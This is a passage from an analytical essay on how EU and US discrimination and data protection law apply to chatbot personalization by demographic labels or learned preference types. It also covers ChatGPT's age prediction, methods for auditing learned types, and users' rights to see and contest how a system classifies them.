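Much chat personalization falls outside discrimination law because the law applies only to particular fields. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that protection in the European Union is widest in employment. The EU's race directive also covers education, housing and other services. Its rules on sex discrimination extend to services but exclude education, advertising and media content. For age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, the directives apply only to work, so a bank in Paris could give customers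 over 65 a shorter explanation of index funds without violating the directives. National laws can go further. Britain's Equality Act 2010, which protects the woman in Leeds, covers age discrimination in most services but allows companies to treat customers differently by age if they can justify it.

US federal discrimination law covers employment, housing, credit and programs that receive federal money. Its rules for businesses open to the public, such as hotels and restaurants, don't prohibit sex discrimination. Some states have broader laws. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind, and in 2023 an appeals court let a woman sue Facebook under it for allegedly keeping insurance ads from women and older people.

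EU law probably covers the job adviser, because the directive on sex discrimination at work applies to access to vocational guidance. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers, unions and employment agencies. A general chatbot that gives career tips may be none of these, but Title VII is much more likely to cover an assistant that a recruiter uses to match people with vacancies. American courts are still deciding how the law applies to software companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a maker of hiring software could be liable as an agent of the employers who used it, but rejected the claim that it was an employment agency.

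The law fits generative AI poorly even within these fields. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that discrimination law presupposes a specific decision, made by an identifiable actor using identifiable criteria. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) also finds shortcomings in existing law. The job adviser is an easier case than most because a claimant can count the vacancies each user hears about. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot gave women less encouragement.

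### Labels and close proxies in Europe

European law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, apart from a few exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims. The developer of the label-based job adviser therefore couldn't defend it by showing that women apply for management jobs less often. Direct discrimination requires less favorable treatment, so using a woman's gender to choose a pronoun would not normally break the law.

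Leaving the label out doesn't always prevent a finding of direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues call a proxy like pregnancy "inextricably linked". British judges ask whether everyone disadvantaged by a criterion has the protected characteristic. Their standard example is a swimming pool that was free for people over the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not, and no woman was disadvantaged in this way, so the policy discriminated directly against men.

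The EU court's approach is somewhat broader. In *WABE* (2021), it found that a workplace ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. That ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so a rule can directly discriminate by religion without an exact link between the two.

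Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant show two things:

- **Proxy capacity:** the criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
- **Proxy use:** the system applies the criterion in a way that significantly contributes to less favorable treatment.

The predictable-hours type would almost certainly not count as a proxy for sex, since a quarter of its members are men and many women belong to the other type. But the system could learn a third type from people who chose answers about returning to work after giving birth. If the assistant withheld management jobs from that type, a court could well find direct discrimination, even though nobody had entered a gender.

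A type combines many choices, so a link like this may not show in any single rating. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Once the school has many female graduates, having attended it reveals little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age may identify only men. Nobody yet knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

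Averages can also hide such a link. In an American census dataset, Weerts and colleagues found a mutual information of only 0.271, on a scale from 0 to 1, between people's sex and their relationship to the head of the household, even though virtually everyone listed as a husband was male and everyone listed as a wife was female. A developer with eight types should therefore examine each type's membership separately.

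For the predictable-hours type, the likely claim is indirect discrimination. The developer could defend the system by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Helping people find jobs with predictable hours is a legitimate aim, but the defense would probably fail because hiding management jobs isn't necessary to achieve it. The assistant could list the jobs with suitable hours first and the others below them.

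The 100 men in the type might also have a claim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, and the Court held that a non-Roma shopkeeper there could complain of ethnic discrimination. It isn't certain that this reasoning extends to sex.

### Data that reveal sensitive information

Data protection law applies to many more chatbots than discrimination law does, because it covers personal data in almost any field. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. CED (2026), a paper from a European dentists' body, describes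 a proposal to add more exceptions.

Article 9 does not list gender or age, so the job adviser's gender label is ordinary personal data. The developer needs a legal basis to use it, but not one of the Article 9 exceptions, which a race label would require.

The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9's list of sensitive data broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anticorruption law that required officials' declarations, including their partners' names, to be published online. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applies to publishing it. In C-252/21 (2023), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court applied Article 9 to records of visits to websites and apps when those records reveal sensitive information. It added that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct,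 and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

These rulings make it risky to assume that a learned type is harmless because nobody asked for sensitive data. Sorensen and colleagues found a cluster that was almost entirely conservative, and a European developer who assigned a user to a cluster like that would probably be processing data that reveal political opinions. The DICES clusters would be much safer because they cut across demographic groups. A political preference type can therefore face stricter rules than a label that records someone as a woman.

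The rulings don't settle how strong the inference has to be. In C-21/23 (2024), the Court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might be buying for someone else, so the inference doesn't have to be certain. But if 43% of a type's members are Muslim, compared with 20% of all users, membership is weak evidence of any one member's religion. If such weak evidence were enough, Article 9 would cover almost every user embedding.

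For advertising, Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data, even with the user's consent. A platform couldn't use a religion label to target ads for interest-free mortgages. If it used a preference for formal answers as a stand-in for religion, the same question about inferred data would arise. The ban doesn't cover gender. It applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover ads in a private chatbot conversation.

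Auditing a system for bias can require data that Article 9 of the GDPR restricts. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and required them to delete it afterward. According to a Council of the EU summary, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow this for providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The EU's data protection bodies responded that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as reported by National Law Review (2026).

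The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and was due to enter into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the clause on data protection refers to a new Article 4a instead of the old exception in Article 10(5). Article 4a is in the Act's general provisions rather than its chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests a wider scope that could include chatbots, most of which are not high-risk. Developers need some exception to check whether a type disadvantages an ethnic or religious minority, though not to compare women with men.

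### Intent and effects in the United States

American law on disparate treatment resembles European law on direct discrimination where a system uses an explicit label. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but many individual women would not outlive the average man, and Title VII protects individuals. If Title VII covers the job adviser, the label-based version very probably violates it.

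American courts are much less willing to treat a proxy as disparate treatment without evidence of intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that the legislature had chosen the preference in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but a woman in the predictable-hours type would face a similar obstacle. She would have to show that the developer used the type in order to steer women away from management, or else rely on disparate impact.

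The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, 2025). An employer whose practice disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

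Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In the example, women hear about management jobs at 56/72, or 78%, of men's rate. That is just below the threshold, though the guidelines cover selecting applicants, not giving advice.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). His order, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), states that people should be treated "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group."

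The effect of the order depends on the field:

- **Employment.** In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional insofar as they base liability on effects alone. On October 16 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent a final rule withdrawing their interpretive parts for review, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Later that month it withdrew its guidance on criminal records. But disparate impact remains in Title VII itself, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) stresses.
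- **Credit.** In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule ending the use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court had recently let one such lawsuit proceed.
- **Housing.** The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own rules on them and leaving the matter to the courts, as National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes.
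- **Federally funded programs.** Several departments, including Justice and Labor, have removed disparate impact from their rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent* (2026). The health department has issued a similar rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyzes. These changes matter more than those in employment, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

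A woman who lost out because of the type-based job adviser could therefore still sue under Title VII, if it applies, but she could expect little help from the federal government. The EEOC also plans to end recordkeeping and reporting requirements, which according to National Law Review could remove the main federal mandate to collect applicants' demographic data. Without such data, she may not be able to show that most members of the type are women.

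A developer who knowingly used the type to exclude women could still be liable for intentional discrimination. When the EEOC withdrew its criminal-records guidance, its chair, Andrea Lucas, said Title VII still prohibits requirements that are "proxies for intentional discrimination" (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Arrest and Conviction Records*, 2026). The Small Business Administration's new rule also lets people use unequal outcomes as evidence of intent.

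State law partly fills the gap. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in effect since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The federal government may challenge these laws. Trump's order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* (2025).

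Federal policy now gives American developers a reason to use learned preference types instead of demographic labels, whatever their effects. Using a label carries legal risk even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. For instance, the new credit rule stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special lending programs. Removing gender from a system's inputs, as Facebook did for its job ads, reduces the risk of a disparate-treatment claim. The results can still be skewed by gender, but federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing that kind of disparity.

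### Groups that match no protected attribute

Now suppose that the predictable-hours type has the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnic groups as all users, but its members still hear of half as many management jobs as everyone else. Neither direct nor indirect discrimination law would help them, because the disadvantage is not connected to a protected attribute.

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should protect people in "algorithmic groups". Some of these groups are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others depend on patterns that mean nothing to people, such as mouse movements. She cites Dutch insurers that charged customers more if their apartment numbers included certain letters.

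European courts are unlikely to protect groups defined by a learned preference, such as one for predictable hours, because the Court of Justice has rejected stronger claims. Wachter points out that it refused to treat obesity or chronic illness as a protected ground in its own right. In *Parris* (2016), it also refused to recognize a combined ground of age and sexual orientation. The claimant's partner was denied a survivor's pension because the couple had not entered a civil partnership before the claimant turned 60, although none was available to them at the time.

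Wachter concedes that algorithmic groups also don't fit the usual reasons for discrimination law. They have no history of oppression, and a system that sorts people by mouse movements doesn't regard anyone as inferior. Her argument instead starts from what the law protects, which is people's ability to plan their lives and to obtain things like work, education and credit. The law is suspicious of decisions based on traits people can't change, and she thinks an algorithm can make a trait unchangeable in practice. She calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it:

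- **Opacity:** people don't know which group they are in or what defines it.
- **Vagueness:** they know that something counts, such as their online behavior, but not how or how much.
- **Instability:** the criteria change before anyone can plan around them.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system uses behavior that people don't control or notice, such as eye movements.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the group corresponds to nothing that people have a word for.

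How far this applies to preference types depends on their design. A user who chooses the answers that determine her type has more control than someone assessed by a camera that tracks her eye movements, and "prefers predictable hours" is an ordinary idea. But she may not know that her ratings affect which jobs she hears about, and her type can change when the developer moves from four types to eight. A user embedding inferred from chat logs would meet most of the five conditions. Wachter adds that transparency alone isn't enough, because learning that a system tracks your eyes doesn't help you control them. The rights of access and explanation in data protection law are therefore only a partial remedy.

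Critics can object that protecting every cluster would defeat the purpose of discrimination law. Nearly every system that learns from data sorts people in ways they can't see or control, so a developer would have to justify every difference in how it treats clusters. Someone who received fewer job suggestions for scrolling slowly would have the same kind of claim as a woman who received fewer because of her sex. Discrimination law singles out sex and race partly because people meet the same disadvantage from one employer, school and landlord after another, but a member of the predictable-hours type can try another job adviser, which will probably sort her differently.

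That reply is persuasive as long as there are many advisers that work differently. It would be much weaker if most employers and job seekers relied on the same model, because people of the same type would then be treated the same way in each application. Even so, the better test would be whether the same people keep losing out, which an auditor can check without deciding that their cluster deserves the same legal protection as sex and race.

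Wachter's proposal is also narrower than the objection assumes. She doesn't claim that using an artificially immutable trait is always wrong, and she accepts that universities may select for intelligence, which applicants can't choose. She suggests combining the theory with a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organizations to show in advance that the data they use for important decisions are acceptable, relevant and reliable. The developer of the job adviser would then have to explain why a preference for predictable hours justifies withholding management jobs, regardless of who belongs to the type. The developer of a chatbot that only shortened its explanation of index funds would not have to provide a comparable justification.

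## Whether people can audit and contest the category they are given

All of these legal claims depend on someone finding out how a system has classified its users. A category is contestable if a person can learn that a system has put her in it, dispute that classification and get it changed. Demographic labels have an advantage because people already know what they mean. But correcting a label doesn't always remove its influence, and a well-designed system can make a learned type easier to change than a label.

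### What a person can correct

If the chatbot's record wrongly gives the age of the woman in Leeds as 76, she will notice the mistake as soon as she sees the record, and she can prove her real age with a birth certificate. If the chatbot gave everyone over 65 shorter medical answers, a newspaper or a charity for older people could understand the problem and take it up without knowing anything about machine learning.

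Changing 76 to 67 wouldn't help her much, though. She would still be in the over-65 band, and no form lets her dispute what the model associates with people that age. If she deleted her age, the model might guess it from her questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that one model's internal activity often matched the group suggested by a conversation's topics, even when the user had stated a different group.

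A learned type gives a user less to dispute than a demographic label does. She can't show that she isn't type A, because nothing outside the system determines who is. If the developer retrains with four types instead of two, type A may no longer exist when someone reviews her complaint. User embeddings are even harder to contest, because a person can't learn anything about herself by reading the numbers in them. Kirk and colleagues gave each participant an embedding the length of ten tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads), which is about 41,000 numbers in a model of the size they used.

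On the other hand, she can change her type by picking detailed answers, but she can't change her age. People seem to value this kind of control, since participants in PRISM-X preferred personalization based on what they had stated or rated over personalization based on what a system had inferred.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already uses a category with features of both demographic labels and learned types, since a model infers whether someone is under 18 or an adult from how they use the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. A later help page adds the general topics of conversation. When the model is unsure or has too little information, the account gets the version for minors.

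The label changes both content and tone. At first it mainly reduced graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Since August 2026, accounts that the system estimates belong to someone under 18 have automatically gone into a teen version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it can answer a request for quick homework help with guiding questions. An OpenAI executive adds in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it shouldn't call itself a friend.

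A ChatGPT user can see which category she is in under her account settings, but she can't edit her date of birth there, and OpenAI may still predict a different age even if she gave her date of birth at sign-up. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whose account moves into teen mode gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

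This is a better way to appeal than most learned types offer, because the category has a plain meaning and users are told about the change. In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age, but its help page says that verification isn't available to every account and that the phone app may show the option to users who can't use it. Adults reclassified by an updated prediction can still verify at any time. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

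Appealing can also require people to disclose more personal information. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who resented this requirement. The system had guessed their age from ordinary use, but they had to show their face or a passport to correct it.

Appeals don't help when the system mistakes a minor for an adult, because few 15-year-olds would complain. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the system made this mistake about 12% of the time, when ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If that rate held for all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. A developer can catch more minors by lowering the threshold for classifying a user as one, but this also puts more adults in teen mode. If the system misclassified 2% of about 900 million adult users, for example,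 teen mode would include 18 million adults along with the 88 million minors it had correctly identified, so about one in six accounts in teen mode would belong to an adult.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested the system from outside in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode.

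The system might have noticed in a longer test, since some of its signals take time to accumulate. Fowler, who worked on the test, answers in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that seven days is already a long time for a child to spend in the adult version.

The chatbot also acknowledged that the user was 13 while the account remained in the adult category. The system could therefore treat the user's age differently in the account settings and in the conversation, and showing people their account category doesn't reveal how the chatbot classifies their age in conversation.

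OpenAI has a reason to demand proof of age, because a teenager can gain access to restricted content by claiming to be an adult. That reason rarely applies to a preference for detailed answers. If the woman in Leeds says she wants the long version, the developer can take her word for it, because she knows best what she wants. A learned preference type could therefore be easier to contest than an age category, provided that the system tells her it has been shortening her answers.

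### How to audit learned types

Individual complaints only reveal problems that people notice and mind. To find the others, an auditor has to compare many users. Take the earlier example of 1,000 users, 200 of them in protected group a, where type 2 contains 60% of group a and 20% of everyone else. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Cross-tabulate the types with labels that users have volunteered.** The auditor should compare the two rates, 60% and 20%, instead of testing how accurately type predicts group, since accuracy can miss even a gap this large. The table won't reveal anything about groups nobody asked about, such as people who write in a regional dialect, or about combinations of groups with too few members.
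2. **Compare how often each labeled group gets each treatment**, such as refusals, warnings, short answers or product suggestions. This includes differences that come from other parts of the system. It misses any treatment that the developer doesn't log, and opposite differences can cancel out. If the chatbot refuses more of group a's medical questions but fewer of its legal ones, its overall refusal rate may look the same as everyone else's.
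3. **Compare the quality of the answers within each type.** The auditor checks whether members of group a in type 2 get more factual errors, or more answers of a kind they didn't want, than the other people in type 2. Satisfaction scores aren't enough, because people who are used to bad service may rate it generously. This comparison also misses a type that serves all its members badly, so the auditor should compare the types with one another too.
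4. **Swap the assigned type while keeping the request the same.** Chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next, so the auditor also has to repeat the request without changing the type, to measure how much the answers differ by chance. Swaps on single requests miss effects that build up over a long conversation. They also leave in place any clues to the user's identity in the wording of the request.
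5. **Repeat the audit after every retraining.** Type 1 and type 2 may trade numbers, so the auditor has to follow people instead of numbers. Even frequent audits miss changes between one retraining and the next if the system keeps updating people's types as they use it.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the swap results with the logs. Suppose the swap confirms the refusal rates from the earlier example, in which the types alone made the chatbot refuse 14% of group a's medical questions and 8% of everyone else's. If the logs show 18% and 8%, the types account for six points of the ten-point gap. The other four may arise because members of group a ask different questions, or because the language model infers their group membership.

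Retraining can also affect groups unequally. If 90 of the 1,000 users change type and 45 of them belong to group a, then 22.5% of that group has moved, compared with under 6% of everyone else. The system would still seem fairly stable overall, because only 9% of users changed type. A difference like this could easily arise when a group's members have rated few answers, because their types rest on less evidence.

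Common Sense Media sent the same mental health prompts from teenagers' accounts before and after teen mode began. The answers became about half as long on average, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% for prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of teen mode from other changes to the model, because the two rounds were weeks apart. Sending the same prompts on the same day with only the age category changed would separate them, but OpenAI can do that much more cleanly than an outsider who has to create new accounts.

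Outside auditors generally have difficulty getting access. X publishes the ratings and code behind Community Notes, which let independent researchers refit its model, but few of the steps above are possible on a chatbot without its developer's cooperation.

### The labels an audit needs

An auditor can swap one learned type for another without knowing anyone's age or ethnicity, but most audit comparisons need demographic labels, which a system of learned types leaves out.

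*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), by McKane Andrus, Elena Spitzer and colleagues, draws on interviews with 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness. Many lacked the demographic data they thought they needed to detect bias. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. They also disagreed about how to define social categories, what counts as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should guess people's demographics at all.

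One answer is to use learned preference types for conditioning and demographic labels for auditing. Sorensen and colleagues take a similar approach, representing people by their values but keeping demographic data to measure disparities. An advantage of this division is that it needs less demographic data. A system that conditions on labels needs every user's label each time it answers, whereas an audit can use a sample of volunteers, store their labels separately and never show them to the chatbot.

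Wrong labels also do less damage in an audit than in conditioning. Labels do poorly at describing individuals, but an audit depends much more on accuracy about groups. Suppose that 5% of people in each group have the wrong label on file. If the chatbot conditioned on the label, 50 of the 1,000 users would get treatment meant for someone else. In the audit, the same errors would shrink the measured gap between group a and everyone else from 40 points to about 33, which an auditor would still notice.

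Using demographic labels to audit a system and learned preference types to personalize its answers also suits both sides, because an audit measures how the system treats people and a personalized answer depends on what they want. An advocate of labels can accept that a chatbot shouldn't use her race to decide how to explain index funds and still insist that someone count how often it fails people of her race.

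Critics can object that this moves the privacy problem without solving it. People may not want a chatbot company to know their religion, even for a good purpose. An outside body could hold the labels, give the developer only totals, and withhold any total that covers very few people. But withholding those totals would hide what happens to the smallest minorities, whose preferences are most at risk of being lost in an average.

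Volunteers may also differ from people who decline. Suppose that in group a, 30% of the members in type 1 volunteer their label but only 10% of those in type 2 do, perhaps because the chatbot serves them badly and they distrust its developer. The auditor would see 24 people from type 1 and 12 from type 2, and conclude that 33% of the group is in type 2, when the true figure is 60%. If everyone else volunteered at the same rate in both types, the gap would appear to be 13 points instead of 40. Asking more users would not correct this bias. A developer could pay a panel assembled by an independent recruiter, or compare the types of volunteers with those of people who declined, since the system has already assigned everyone a type. In this example, the comparison would show that people in type 2 volunteer less often, and the auditor could weight the results accordingly. Weighting would not fully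 correct the bias if the people in type 2 who declined belonged to group a more often than those who volunteered.

The most serious objection to collecting demographic labels for audits is that the data can be misused, even without names. In 1942 the United States Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans in cities, which helped it plan their internment. A table of religion by neighborhood, or by the preference type a chatbot assigns, could be dangerous in the same way. Developers can reduce the risk by collecting only the labels that a planned comparison needs and deleting them afterward. Where a government persecutes a minority, it may be wiser not to collect labels that identify its members and to accept a weaker audit.

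Using demographic labels to check a model but not to condition its answers has exceptions. A chatbot can't tell someone whether the military draft applies to him without knowing his sex. Protections for minors depend on age, and a 14-year-old shouldn't escape them by repeatedly choosing unrestricted answers. Fixing a problem found in an audit can also require labels. If one group gets more errors, the developer can often improve the model for everyone who asks similar questions, but some remedies, such as retraining the model to reduce errors for whichever labeled group has the worst results, use the labels in training. For the length, tone and format of ordinary answers, though, keeping labels for audits seems better.

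### Making a type visible

A value profile is a short text, so the woman in Leeds can read it to learn how the chatbot classifies her, which even a good audit wouldn't show her. Sorensen and colleagues didn't train the model that writes the profiles, partly to keep them easy for people to understand. Each of their clusters also has a profile, so a type can be described in readable text instead of by a number. They suggest clusters partly to reduce the privacy concerns of inferring a separate profile for every person.

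Editing a profile helps only if the text determines the output. In Sorensen and colleagues' system it largely does, because the model that predicts a person's ratings receives her profile and the item to be rated, but not her past ratings. If she replaces "values brevity" with "wants full explanations", her old ratings can't counteract the edit. They also found that predictions changed in understandable ways when the profiles differed in meaning. The system loses some accuracy because a profile leaves out part of the information in a person's ratings. They tested predicted ratings, not a chatbot's written answers, which might follow an edited profile less closely.

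A profile can be readable without having this much control. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, present a method called BLUE for recommending products and places. A small language model reads a user's history and writes several candidate profiles. No profile is the single correct one, so training rewards those that help to predict what the user chooses next:

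total reward = text reward + embedding reward

- The text reward is 1 if the language model, given the profile, picks the user's next item from a list, and 0 if it doesn't.
- The embedding reward rises as the user's embedding gets closer to that item's embedding and further from those of other items.

BLUE computes the embedding reward twice, once from the profile alone and once from the profile together with the user's ten most recent items. Adding recent items helps recommendations by capturing the user's current interests, but it makes it harder for her to contest those recommendations through her profile. She could delete "buys running shoes" from her profile and still see running shoes because her last ten items included three pairs.

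The reward also doesn't measure whether the profile is true or whether the user recognizes herself in it. If "young mother" improved the predictions, training would favor the phrase even for users without children. Such a profile would still be useful to an auditor looking for proxies, and a user might well want to correct it.

An auditor can test whether a displayed profile matters by changing only its text, then only the user's history. If the results hardly change when the text does, editing it gives the user very little control.

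Developers can also display what a chatbot infers about its user. Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues built such a display for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes to read estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama 2, an open chatbot. A panel beside the chat showed these estimates and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could also set an attribute to a chosen value, and the system then pushed the model's internal activity toward that value.

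Nineteen people tried a dashboard that showed a chatbot's estimates about them and let them change the settings. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right about 78% of the time. Participants liked seeing the estimates, and some were surprised that the chatbot made any. By changing the settings and comparing the answers, they found biased behavior they could not otherwise have noticed, and they felt more in control. The study was too small and too short to show whether people would keep using a dashboard after the novelty wore off.

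Chen and colleagues' dashboard uses one set of probes to read the model's estimates and another to change them, because the probes that read best weren't the ones that steered best. A user could therefore set her education to "college" and see the display change without being sure that every effect of the old estimate had gone. Probes can read only attributes that someone has named and trained them on, so they suit demographic guesses better than a learned type that nobody has described.

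### Rights of access and explanation

In the European Union, the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, even if the company doesn't volunteer it. This generally includes any profile or category the company has inferred. A company that stores "type 2" with a user's account would normally have to disclose that label in a form the user can understand, and an unexplained list of 41,000 numbers would probably not be enough.

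When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people, they have a stronger right and can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case, C-203/22 (2025), began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information, including a score, that indicated very good credit.

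The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company could not meet this requirement by sending her a complicated formula, but it might by telling her how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

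This kind of explanation works even for a type without a name. A developer could tell the woman in Leeds that she got short answers because she had picked the concise answer all three times. If she had picked the detailed one twice, the probability that she is type A would have been 18% instead of 95%. A developer can produce the same sort of explanation for a user embedding by running the encoder again with different choices, and she wouldn't need to know what the numbers in the embedding mean.

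But most personalization in a chatbot falls below the legal threshold. Shortening an explanation of index funds or using a friendlier tone isn't a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A system that screens job applicants by type would be much more likely to qualify. The blood thinner answer that left out the risk of bleeding is a harder case. The omission could seriously affect the patient, but a court might not regard an answer as a decision about the person who asked. An adult in ChatGPT's teen mode would have to argue that losing access to some content affects her as significantly as a refusal of credit.

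A user's right to correct inaccurate data is less useful for contesting a learned preference type than a demographic label. She can have her age corrected if it is recorded as 76 and she is 67, but "Type A, probability 0.95" may be correctly calculated from her choices and still misrepresent what she wants. She can object to the processing if the company's legal basis for it is legitimate interests, although the company may continue if it has compelling grounds.

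These rights vary by country. British data protection law still resembles the GDPR, but British courts don't have to follow European rulings made after 2020. The United States has no general federal right of this kind. In California, the attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers' right to know what data a business holds about them includes the business's inferences about them. None of these laws clearly entitles the woman in Leeds to longer answers, but a setting for answer length would let her choose them without having to prove that a short answer had harmed her.
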